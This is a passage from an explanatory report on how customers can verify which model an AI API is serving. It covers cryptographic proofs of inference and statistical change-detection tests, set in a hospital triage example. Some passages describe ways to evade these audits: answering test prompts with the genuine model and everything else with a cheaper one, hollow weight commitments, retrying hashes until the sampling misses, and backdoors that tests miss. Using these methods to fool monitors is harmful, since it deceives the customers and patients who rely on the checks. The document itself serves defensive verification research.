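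A signature on tokens can show that nobody altered them after signing, whereas the prototype checks which weights produced them. Anthropic does not explain how the prototype does this. One of *DiFR*'s authors works at Anthropic, but the update does not mention *DiFR*'s method.

Anthropic has renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification". It says the old name suggested too narrow an approach, because its aim was always high assurance in the integrity of its tokens, which it can achieve in several ways.

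All of this is the company's own account. The update gives no error rates, no share of traffic checked and no outside confirmation. It also offers customers no way to run the check, so the hospital could not use the prototype to find out which weights produced the rating for the man with chest pain.

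## Cryptographic proofs of inference

Checking a model's output by re-running the request requires the model's weights, which a hospital renting a closed model does not have. With a proof of inference, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights once, then supplies a proof file with each answer. Anyone can use the file to check that the committed weights produce that answer from that input. The hospital can do this on an ordinary computer, without trusting the provider or a chip maker.

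The main obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, though one speaker there said researchers had been narrowing the gap over the past two years. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, proved models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of complete answers from two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3, at about 174 and 86 tokens a minute. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. DeepProve starts from the finished answer, so it does not have to prove the slower process of generating it.

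### How a provider proves an answer

The provider converts the weights to whole numbers and publishes a commitment to them. For each request, it runs the model using only whole-number additions, multiplications and table lookups, and keeps every intermediate result. It then builds a proof that each step follows from the one before, and the hospital checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the answer.

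The method is useful only if checking takes far less work than the original calculation. Random tests make this possible. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the provider multiplies a matrix *A* with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) by a matrix *B* with rows (5, 2) and (1, 6). The correct product has rows (11, 10) and (19, 30), but the provider claims that the last entry is 31.

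A checker can expose this without multiplying the matrices. It picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and multiplies both sides of the claim by them as a vector. *B* turns (3, 7) into (29, 45), and *A* turns that into (103, 267). The claimed product turns (3, 7) into (103, 274), so the claim is false. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 75 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion for the full product. A false claim passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error, which is very unlikely when the checker draws them from a large range.

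The hospital cannot run even this test, because it does not have the weights. Proof systems such as Sable and DeepProve therefore use a procedure called sumcheck, which takes a few short messages to reduce a claim about a whole table to a claim about one number, a randomly weighted sum of the table's entries. The provider then shows that the committed weights give that sum. Sable works backwards through the model, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about that layer's input, until it reaches the text of the request. For functions such as exponentials, the provider shows that every pair of input and output appears in a public lookup table.

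In a live exchange, the hospital would have to supply the random numbers. Instead, the provider derives them by hashing the messages it has already fixed, a technique called Fiat–Shamir. The provider cannot know the numbers before it fixes the messages, and anyone can repeat the hashing later. The proof is then a file that the hospital can keep with the patient's record.

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so two different numbers can count as equal. If the prime were 97, for example, 100 and 3 would count as equal, and a provider could swap one for the other without breaking any rule. Sable prevents this by using a prime of about 2.1 billion and bounding every intermediate value.

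### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Let *C* be the published commitment, *x* the full input and *y* the answer. The provider proves the statement

there are weights *W* and a secret number *s* such that Commit(*W*, *s*) = *C* and *F*(*W*, *x*) = *y*,

where *F* is a publicly defined procedure for running the model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define the properties that a proof system of this kind must have. Applied to the triage assistant, they are:

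- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest provider can produce a proof that an honest checker accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a provider with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights or the intermediate results except that the statement is true.

Completeness ensures that an honest provider can defend a correct rating, soundness protects the hospital, and zero knowledge protects the provider's trade secrets. None of these properties concerns the quality of the committed model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model but sets many of its weights to zero or to simple patterns, so that running it takes little computation. Every proof would still be valid, so the hospital's board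 would have to discover the weakness through its own tests.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, of which roughly 17 billion take part in computing any one token. That makes it far larger than the models in the attestation experiments. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

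| Quantity | Measured value |
|---|---|
| Prover speed | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 processor cores |
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 18.8 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times across all runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

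The baseline in the last row is vLLM processing the same text as a prompt. Writing an answer one token at a time uses more GPU time than reading it, so the overhead relative to a normal conversation would probably be lower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds.

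Solberg notes that FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together. A full batch of 1,024-token requests would therefore take nearly four minutes, too long for a nurse to wait before treating a patient. The hospital could still check the proof afterwards. If the provider had kept the exact input, the hospital could also ask for proofs of disputed ratings only, which would make the seventyfold overhead unimportant.

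The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, works only with mixture-of-experts models and does not cover random sampling. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Anthropic warns that someone who measured how long each proof took might learn something about the weights.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the text in the window and does not check how that text was produced. This is not enough for the triage assistant, even though its rating could be a single token. If a dishonest provider inserted "the pain is clearly muscular" into the assistant's explanation, the genuine model might well continue with a low urgency rating, and the proof of that rating would be valid. The hospital should therefore require proof of every token in the reply. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, by Ticong, reports that the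 researchers found no measurable difference in speed when they proved every token.

The hospital also needs to get the commitment from someone it trusts to vouch for the model's identity, such as the auditor who tested it. If the provider supplied a new commitment with each answer, it could change the model every day and still produce a valid proof for every answer.

Between March and June, a busy service could use up the 16 million requests its commitment allows and need a new commitment. Commitments contain secret random values, so the new one would presumably look different even if the weights were the same. The provider would then have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, or an auditor would have to confirm it.

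The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the completeness, soundness and zero knowledge of the protocol. Song reports that the results on soundness and zero knowledge apply to single requests, and that the team has not yet formalised zero knowledge for batches. Two programs check the protocol's proofs. The team has proved that the slow one, written in Lean, accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one, written in C++, has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the Lean program on every test proof.

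No part of the prover is formally verified. This matters less for the hospital, because a faulty prover cannot make a correct checker accept a false statement, but a fault could expose the provider's weights. Anthropic also does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The hospital could reasonably use the slow checker for a disputed rating.

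Outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one being sold, which is the use closest to the nurse's question. But FlashProve is unmaintained research code, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in commercial Claude services. FlashProve is also separate from the prototype that the company runs on its live traffic.

### An integer model and an ordinary one

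A proof needs an exactly defined function, but ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies with server load. FlashProve therefore replaces Llama 4 Maverick with a version that uses only whole numbers, so it does not prove the calculation that a normal server performs.

To see how well the two versions agree, the researchers took 192 stored replies that ordinary floating-point software had generated and checked whether each token was also the integer model's first choice. According to Ticong, no reply matched at every position. They scored the replies without building full proofs for them.

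This result is less surprising given a separate measurement on Wikipedia text, which Solberg cites. The integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set and 9.4 per cent in another. If each token differed independently with a probability of 6.8 per cent, a 100-token reply would match throughout with a probability of 0.932<sup>100</sup>, or less than one in a thousand. A failed match is therefore no reason to suspect a substitution.

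FlashProve has an optional rule that tolerates some deviation from the model's first choice, within limits that the checker sets. Acceptance under this rule does not establish how the text was generated. As with the tolerance in a re-run, a provider could settle close decisions in favour of the less urgent rating.

The hospital could instead use the integer model for the service itself, and the nurse would then receive exactly the text that the proof covers. But the integer model is a different system from the floating-point one, so the board would have to run its March tests on the version that the hospital will use in June.

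### Sable

Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, designed Sable around an integer model that a provider would serve directly. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the point where the model stops writing. It also covers random sampling. The seed is derived from a number that the customer supplies, so the provider cannot try different seeds until it gets a convenient answer.

Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a public model with 32 billion parameters. It took 398 seconds to prove a sequence of 16,384 tokens, sixteen times FlashProve's limit. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

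Exactness comes with some loss of accuracy. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the 16-bit original at 86.3 per cent of positions, and its perplexity is 8.3 per cent higher. The effect on tasks seems smaller. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems. These scores give some reason to expect a similar standard of triage, but individual patients could still get different ratings.

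Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits public models, where it has an advantage over FlashProve. Sable's commitment is a plain Merkle root, which the hospital can recompute from the published weights without trusting anyone else. The same root works for any number of proofs, so it would not need renewing between March and June.

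### Proving a sample of the calculation

A provider can reduce the computation needed for a proof by recording the whole calculation and proving only randomly chosen parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the intermediate results in a Merkle tree, then opens entries along random paths through the model. On Llama-2-7B, the method brought proving time well below the minutes that a full proof takes. Song reports that another system, SLP, proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model in 1,259 seconds, but it does not hide the weights.

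FlashProve-Next uses random sampling to verify models served with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Song, an independent researcher, released it as a preprint in the same month as FlashProve. The server answers normally and records intermediate results. Afterwards, the provider commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen blocks were computed correctly. Each check starts from the server's recorded input to that block and allows for the rounding in one operation, so small differences do not build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, the check rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks.

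As with sampled log entries, *k* random samples all miss a bad share σ of the calculation with probability (1 − σ)<sup>*k*</sup>. At a threshold of one half, with 105 samples, this is 2<sup>−105</sup>. But the provider generates the random choices by hashing its own commitment. If the samples hit a bad block, it can change a random value in the commitment, hash again and get new samples. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> such attempts, about 18 billion billion. The probability that any of them succeeds is then at most

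2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>,

or about one in 2.2 trillion.

FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in all. The pools cover the processing of the input, the computation behind the answer, and the choice of tokens. With a single pool, a provider could exploit long inputs by using a cheaper model for the entire answer. If a patient's file had 10,000 tokens and the answer had 500, generating the answer would be only about 5 per cent of the work, so the provider could stay far below the threshold.

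The guarantee does not cover changes below the threshold. Song acknowledges that the proved statement tolerates a provider that skips just under half of the calculation in a pool, or substitutes just under half of the tokens, in every response. The same formula suggests that the samples would nearly always expose changes that large. Small changes are much easier to hide:

| Share of a pool that is bad | Probability that one set of 105 samples misses it | Average number of attempts needed |
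|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2<sup>−105</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 30 per cent | 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 10 per cent | 0.000016 | 64,000 |
| 1 token in 500 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

The last row matters most in triage. If the assistant writes 500 tokens and the provider changes only the rating, the first proof will probably succeed. FlashProve-Next is designed to catch providers that save money by using a smaller or quantized model. Song lists small changes to the output, made after the full calculation, among the attacks it does not try to stop. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would require 691 samples from each pool and 6.6 times as much computation for proving, and a single altered token would still fall below the threshold.

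### Hidden prompts and linked turns

A proof about the weights alone would not reveal the new line about avoiding needless emergency ratings. FlashProve-Next's proof therefore also covers the hidden prompt, the sampling rule and the model's hidden reasoning text. The provider's published identifier is a hash that depends on the weights and the prompt. If the provider added a line in May, it would have to publish a new identifier, and the hospital would know something had changed. In one test, the checker rejected a proof made with an altered hidden prompt.

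FlashProve-Next also links the turns of a conversation. After turn *i*, the provider publishes a hash that covers the model's identifier, the session, the turn number, the messages, any hidden history and the previous turn's hash. In simplified form, this is

St<sub>*i*</sub> = Hash(*model*, *session*, *i*, St<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *request*, *answer*, *history*, *random number*).

The proof for the next turn must start from this value, so a provider could not quietly replace the nurse's earlier messages or drop part of the hidden history. It could still return to an older point in the conversation and continue from there, and the hospital would notice only if its software had kept the latest hash.

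The evidence for FlashProve-Next is still limited. Its complete proof of a full reply used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took about 570 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds to generate the reply. That run used 153 samples. Its random seed came from outside the provider, which prevents unlimited retries but requires a trusted source. For a model with 4 billion parameters, Song used only a few samples. For one with 30 billion parameters, the test covered a component of the system and revealed that component's weights. The zero-knowledge argument for the fastest version is also unfinished.

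| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model with a full-strength proof | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Calculation proved | Integer version | Integer version | Samples of ordinary serving |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but not fully proved |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
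| Proving time | 72 to 94 times prompt processing | 41 to 50 times integer inference | About 103 times generation |

The proving times have different baselines, and each developer measured its own system. To keep the total cost of proofs no higher than the cost of serving, Song suggests that a provider commit to every response and then prove a random 1 per cent of them. That would discourage a provider from using a cheaper model routinely, but the hospital would still want to be able to demand a proof for a particular patient.

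### Proofs of training

Sometimes the weights are supposed to change. Suppose the provider tells the hospital in May that it will train the triage assistant further on new guidelines. The June commitment will differ from the March one, and the hospital will want to know that the update was the one it agreed to.

A proof of training in the strict sense could establish this. The provider would commit to the March weights, the guidelines and the June weights, and then prove that the declared training procedure turns the March weights into the June weights. A hidden instruction to rate chest pain as less urgent would make the proof fail, unless it was already in the training data. Liang and colleagues report that early practical systems were largely limited to very simple models such as logistic regression. A later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes for each training step on an image-recognition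 network. Training a language model can take many thousands of steps, each requiring far more computation.

zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by proving something weaker. It shows that the finished model reaches a certain score on text chosen by an auditor:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and what range of scores is acceptable.
2. The provider commits to the updated weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test text and reveals it.
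4. The provider runs the committed model on the text and proves the resulting score without revealing the weights.

The order matters because the provider cannot adjust the weights to suit questions it has not yet seen. The system can also compare the updated model with an earlier committed version. The hospital's board could write new chest-pain cases after the June commitment and require proof that the June weights score at least as well on them as the March weights.

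Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate measurements for each operation on a sequence of 512 tokens, so a complete audit with many cases would take longer.

A good score does not show that the provider followed the declared procedure. If the provider had also trained the model on complaints about overcrowding, the model might still do well on the board's cases. A model with a backdoor would also pass, unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. For now, a hospital that needs evidence about the training would have to rely on attested records or an auditor with access to the training logs.

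### What two valid proofs establish

Suppose the hospital obtained the commitment *C* on 1 March from the auditor who tested the assistant. It holds one proof for a request *x*<sub>1</sub> made that day and another for the disputed request *x*<sub>2</sub> on 1 June. Both proofs cover every token of the reply, and both are valid against *C* under an exact rule such as Sable's. Then, except with negligible probability, the following statement is true:

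There is one set of weights *W*, fixed when the provider published *C*, such that *F*(*W*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) = *y*<sub>1</sub> and *F*(*W*, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *y*<sub>2</sub>.

The weights must be the same in both cases because the provider cannot open one commitment to two different sets. The statement holds whichever machine produced the answers, and even if the provider first used another model and computed the proof later, because the committed model still gives *y*<sub>2</sub> for *x*<sub>2</sub>. It covers only these two requests, so the provider may have used other weights for the next patient. A filter or router acting outside *F* would need its own proof.

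The inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> include everything the model read, so the hospital must either see the system prompt and saved notes or hold commitments to them. If the prompt or saved notes differ between March and June, the proofs are still valid, but the hospital has to find out whether the difference affected the rating. It can ask the provider for a third proof, this time running the March prompt on the man's notes. If the assistant served *F* in March and always takes the most probable token, the result is exactly what the March system would have answered. If that result differs from the June rating, the new prompt caused the change, and the hospital learns this without anyone outside the company seeing the weights.

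## Statistical tests from outside

Signed records, attestation and cryptographic proofs depend on the provider's cooperation. Without it, a hospital can still compare the assistant's answers with earlier ones. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so a single different answer is weak evidence of a change. The hospital can instead use a two-sample test to assess whether the answers collected in June come from the same distribution as those collected in March.

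### One test, step by step

To compare two sets of answers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *y* and *y*′ be two March answers to the same prompt, and *z* and *z*′ two June answers. Let *k* count the positions at which two answers contain the same token. Then

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

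where E means the average over all such pairs. If nothing has changed, a March answer agrees with a June answer about as often as with another March answer, and the distance is close to zero.

Suppose the hospital sent the triage assistant the same test notes ten times in March and ten times in June, and each answer was a single rating. In March the assistant rated them level 2 eight times and level 3 twice, and in June the counts were reversed.

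1. Among the March ratings, 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree, a share of 0.644.
2. Among the June ratings, the share is also 0.644.
3. Of the 100 pairs that join a March rating to a June rating, 32 agree, a share of 0.32.
4. The distance is 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.65.
5. The hospital shuffles all 20 ratings, deals them into two groups of ten and calculates the distance again. It repeats this many times.
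6. About 2.3 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of at least 0.65. This share is the p-value.

The shuffling is called a permutation test. It works because the labels "March" and "June" would be arbitrary if the system had not changed. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5 per cent, an unchanged system will set off a false alarm in at most about 5 per cent of checks.

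The hospital would raise an alarm here. But if the ratings had moved from seven and three to three and seven, the p-value would be 18 per cent and the hospital would do nothing. The test's power, the probability that it detects a real change, depends on the size of the change and the number of answers. With 20 answers from each month in the same proportions, the p-value would fall to 2.6 per cent.

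This distance can miss some changes no matter how many answers the hospital collects, because it treats each position in the text separately. Suppose half the March answers read "urgent, cardiac" and half "stable, muscular", while half the June answers read "urgent, muscular" and half "stable, cardiac". Each word is as common in its position as it was before, so the distance is zero. Gao and colleagues also tried measures that can detect any difference, but these needed far more answers.

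In the main experiment, the researchers asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and collected ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each. With the false alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against versions of five models that were quantized or watermarked, meaning that their text carried a hidden statistical pattern. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

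The test also loses power when the service returns plain text, because the tester then has to compare characters instead of tokens. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the test still detected a 4-bit version every time, but an 8-bit version only 7 per cent of the time, barely above its false alarm rate.

A test can sometimes detect an update even when its questions cover a different subject. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia passages changed enough for the test to detect the change more than half the time, even after one pass through the training data.

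In the summer of 2024, researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies selling Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The baseline was a local copy of the model, but the test works equally well with earlier answers from the same service, the only baseline available to customers of a closed model.

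### Cheaper tests for frequent checks

Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its leading candidates for each token. These reveal more than the chosen token does. Chauvin and colleagues used them to monitor the 189 endpoints on which they found 37 suspected changes. Their software sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the log-probabilities. Because these fluctuate with server load, the test compares averages:

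*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>|,

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> are the average log-probabilities of candidate *i* in the earlier and later samples, and *n* is the number of candidates. If one candidate's average moves from −0.2 to −0.5 and another's from −2.0 to −1.5, *S* is 0.4. Shuffling the samples then gives a p-value as before.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five small models, made by training them slightly further, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. Log-probability tracking had an average detection score of 0.915, where guessing would score 0.5. Gao's test scored 0.670, and a test using algebra questions scored 0.878. Sampling once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking, $146 with Gao's test and $332 with the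 algebra questions.

The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. A March 2025 survey in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI as returning them for the top 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic as returning none.

A later method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are practically tied. At a temperature of 0, most prompts always produce the same first token, even after a slight change to the weights. At a border input, tiny rounding differences determine which token is chosen, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. A slight change to the weights breaks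 the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

The tester finds border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. This worked on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. The tester then samples each border input 50 times to establish the baseline and three times at every later check.

If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so using one border input would cause far too many false alarms. With five independent border inputs, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to all five only about once in 1,000 checks. B3IT averages the differences across the five prompts. On an extended version of TinyChange, its detection score was 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Gao's test, run at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at the same cost.

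Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The hospital could not run B3IT in this form on GPT-6 Astra or on the newest version of Anthropic's developer interface, because neither lets customers set the temperature to 0.

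Frequent checks create another problem. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an hourly test of an unchanged system would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, accumulates evidence from successive checks instead of judging each one alone. For each check, it collects 800 answers of a few tokens to a fixed set of prompts. It converts the answers into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content, and calculates the energy distance for each prompt:

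2E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖,

where *X* and *X*′ are baseline vectors and *Y* and *Y*′ are later ones. The logic is the same as for the MMD, but with distances between answers instead of agreements. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the system declares a change and adopts the latest answers as its new baseline.

The researchers tested Stability Monitor in controlled trials with hourly checks. They switched to another family of models, upgraded a model, replaced the serving software, quantized the weights to 8 bits and lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Stability Monitor detected the first four changes at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect the temperature change, which shows the benefit of accumulating evidence. The paper reports no false-alarm rate.

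The team also monitored several companies serving the model Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's service found a change, while checks of the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, found none. In December, Stability Monitor flagged Parasail's service, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### Providers that recognise the test

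A provider could easily tell a test prompt, such as the letter "x" sent every hour, from a nurse's question. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with known test questions, send the matches to the genuine model and answer everything else with a cheaper one. The provider would pass every test while saving money on most of its traffic. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this scheme could create inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. These risks may deter a provider, but they do not make the test harder to evade.

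Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, try to make the test queries look like ordinary traffic. They take 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and send each one to the service only once, because repeated prompts could reveal the test. They do the repeated sampling on their own copy of the model, generating 100 answers to each prompt.

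The tester scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of candidates its tokens stand, on a logarithmic scale. The service's answer then gets a place *r* between 0 and 1 among the local answers. If the service runs the same model, every place is equally likely, so the places for many prompts should be spread evenly. If it runs a different model, its answers may cluster at one end. The test measures the unevenness with

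ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub>]²,

where *n* is the number of prompts and *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th smallest place.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced between none and all of their answers, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average power was 39 to 64 per cent against 4-bit versions of three models, compared with 21 to 63 per cent for Gao's test. Zhu's test averaged 86 to 90 per cent against a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions.

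Ordinary-looking prompts offer limited protection against a provider that knows the method. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a provider could send the genuine model only those prompts likely to produce unusual scores, but did not test this. The method also requires a copy of the model, so the hospital could not use it on Claude or GPT-6.

Without a local copy, the hospital has to send its March prompts again in June, and the provider could have stored them. The hospital can make the prompts harder to recognise by writing them as realistic patient notes, sending them from the nurses' usual account and spreading the repeats over several weeks. It should also keep some test cases secret for later use, but because those have no March answers, they can show only whether the system's ratings are poor, not whether they have changed.

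### Differences that do no harm

Two distributions can differ for trivial reasons. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, Gao's test flagged a hosted Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model 21 per cent of the time. Parasail's change of hardware was also a real change, but nobody showed that it made the answers worse. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama models on programming tasks, how much their text differed was only moderately related to how much their accuracy differed.

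Honest providers also serve the same model in different ways. They use different default temperatures, cutoffs for unlikely tokens and repetition penalties, and may add a system prompt. A test that compares their answers with those from a single reference installation can report a different model when only one of these settings differs.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from October 2026, address this with a test that allows for a whole range of honest configurations. They want to catch a provider that answers only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and scores each answer with a local copy of the advertised model:

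*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>*t*</sub>²).

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, which is higher when the local model assigns that token a lower probability. *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average surprisal at that position under the local model's predictions, and σ<sub>*t*</sub>² is its variance. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

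The auditor then adjusts the temperature used in the scoring until the 200 scores add up to as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which raise or lower the predictability of the whole batch. An answer from another model still scores high, because it often contains words that are unlikely under the advertised model at any temperature. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations would explain. The researchers set this limit by simulating 16 to 19 honest configurations for each type of test, and it ranged from five to eight answers out of 200.

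On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. Without repetition penalties in the simulated configurations, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service would have risen to 26.9 per cent in one test.

The researchers also simulated providers that replaced 10 per cent of their answers with those of another model. API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. When the answers were long, it almost never detected one substitute, an earlier release of the advertised model served by its developer. The detection rate for that substitute was 7 per cent even when a quarter of the answers were replaced.

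Mei and colleagues also adapted Gao's test and the rank-based test to tolerate the same range of honest configurations. Neither adapted test caught any of the main substitutions at the 10 per cent rate. Mei and colleagues developed API-TAIL and modified the other tests themselves, but the comparison shows how much power a test can lose when it has to accept every honest variation.

API-TAIL checks whether a provider serves the advertised model in some acceptable way, not whether the service has changed since March. For example, it deliberately ignores changes to the temperature setting, even though the hospital's board may have approved a particular one. The hospital can allow for harmless variation in its own tests by collecting the March answers over several days and at different hours, so that the baseline includes ordinary fluctuations in server load.

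| Test | Baseline | Answers per check | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Earlier answers or a local copy | 250 | None |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Local copy | 100 | None |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier answers | 1 an hour, then averaged | Log-probabilities |
| B3IT | Earlier answers | 15 | Temperature of 0 |
| Stability Monitor | Earlier answers | 800 | None |
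| API-TAIL | Local copy | 200 | None |

### Rare changes

These tests work best when a change affects many answers. If a change affects a share *p* of prompts, the probability that *n* random queries all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, as with sampled log entries.

| Share of prompts affected | Probability that 1,000 queries all miss it | Queries needed for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it once |
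|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004 per cent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 per cent | 29,956 |

The number of queries needed to detect a change is roughly three divided by the share of prompts affected. The same rule gives an upper limit on that share when a test finds no altered answers. If the hospital sends 1,000 random cases, can recognise every altered answer and finds none, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the change affects at most about 3 cases in 1,000. That could still be about 300 people a year in a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients annually.

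In practice, the hospital would not recognise every altered answer. If the unaltered assistant gives an odd rating to one patient in 1,000 by chance, 30,000 queries will produce about 30 such ratings, plus about three caused by the alteration. A two-sample test on the whole batch would have little chance of detecting the extra three.

The hospital can do better by choosing its queries. Suppose one patient in 100 has chest pain, and an alteration affects one in 100 of those patients, or one in 10,000 overall. A thousand random cases would probably include no affected patient, but a thousand chest-pain cases would almost certainly include at least one. This works only if the hospital guesses the right subject, and it does not help against a backdoor whose trigger no efficient test can find.

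### What "no change detected" means

A high p-value does not prove that two distributions are the same, but it is stronger evidence when the test has more power to detect the change the hospital is worried about. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the provider has quantized the model, and it runs a test with 77 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the test detects nothing, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. If the power is only 7 per cent, as it was for Gao's test against one 8-bit model, the same result leaves the chance at almost 20 per cent.

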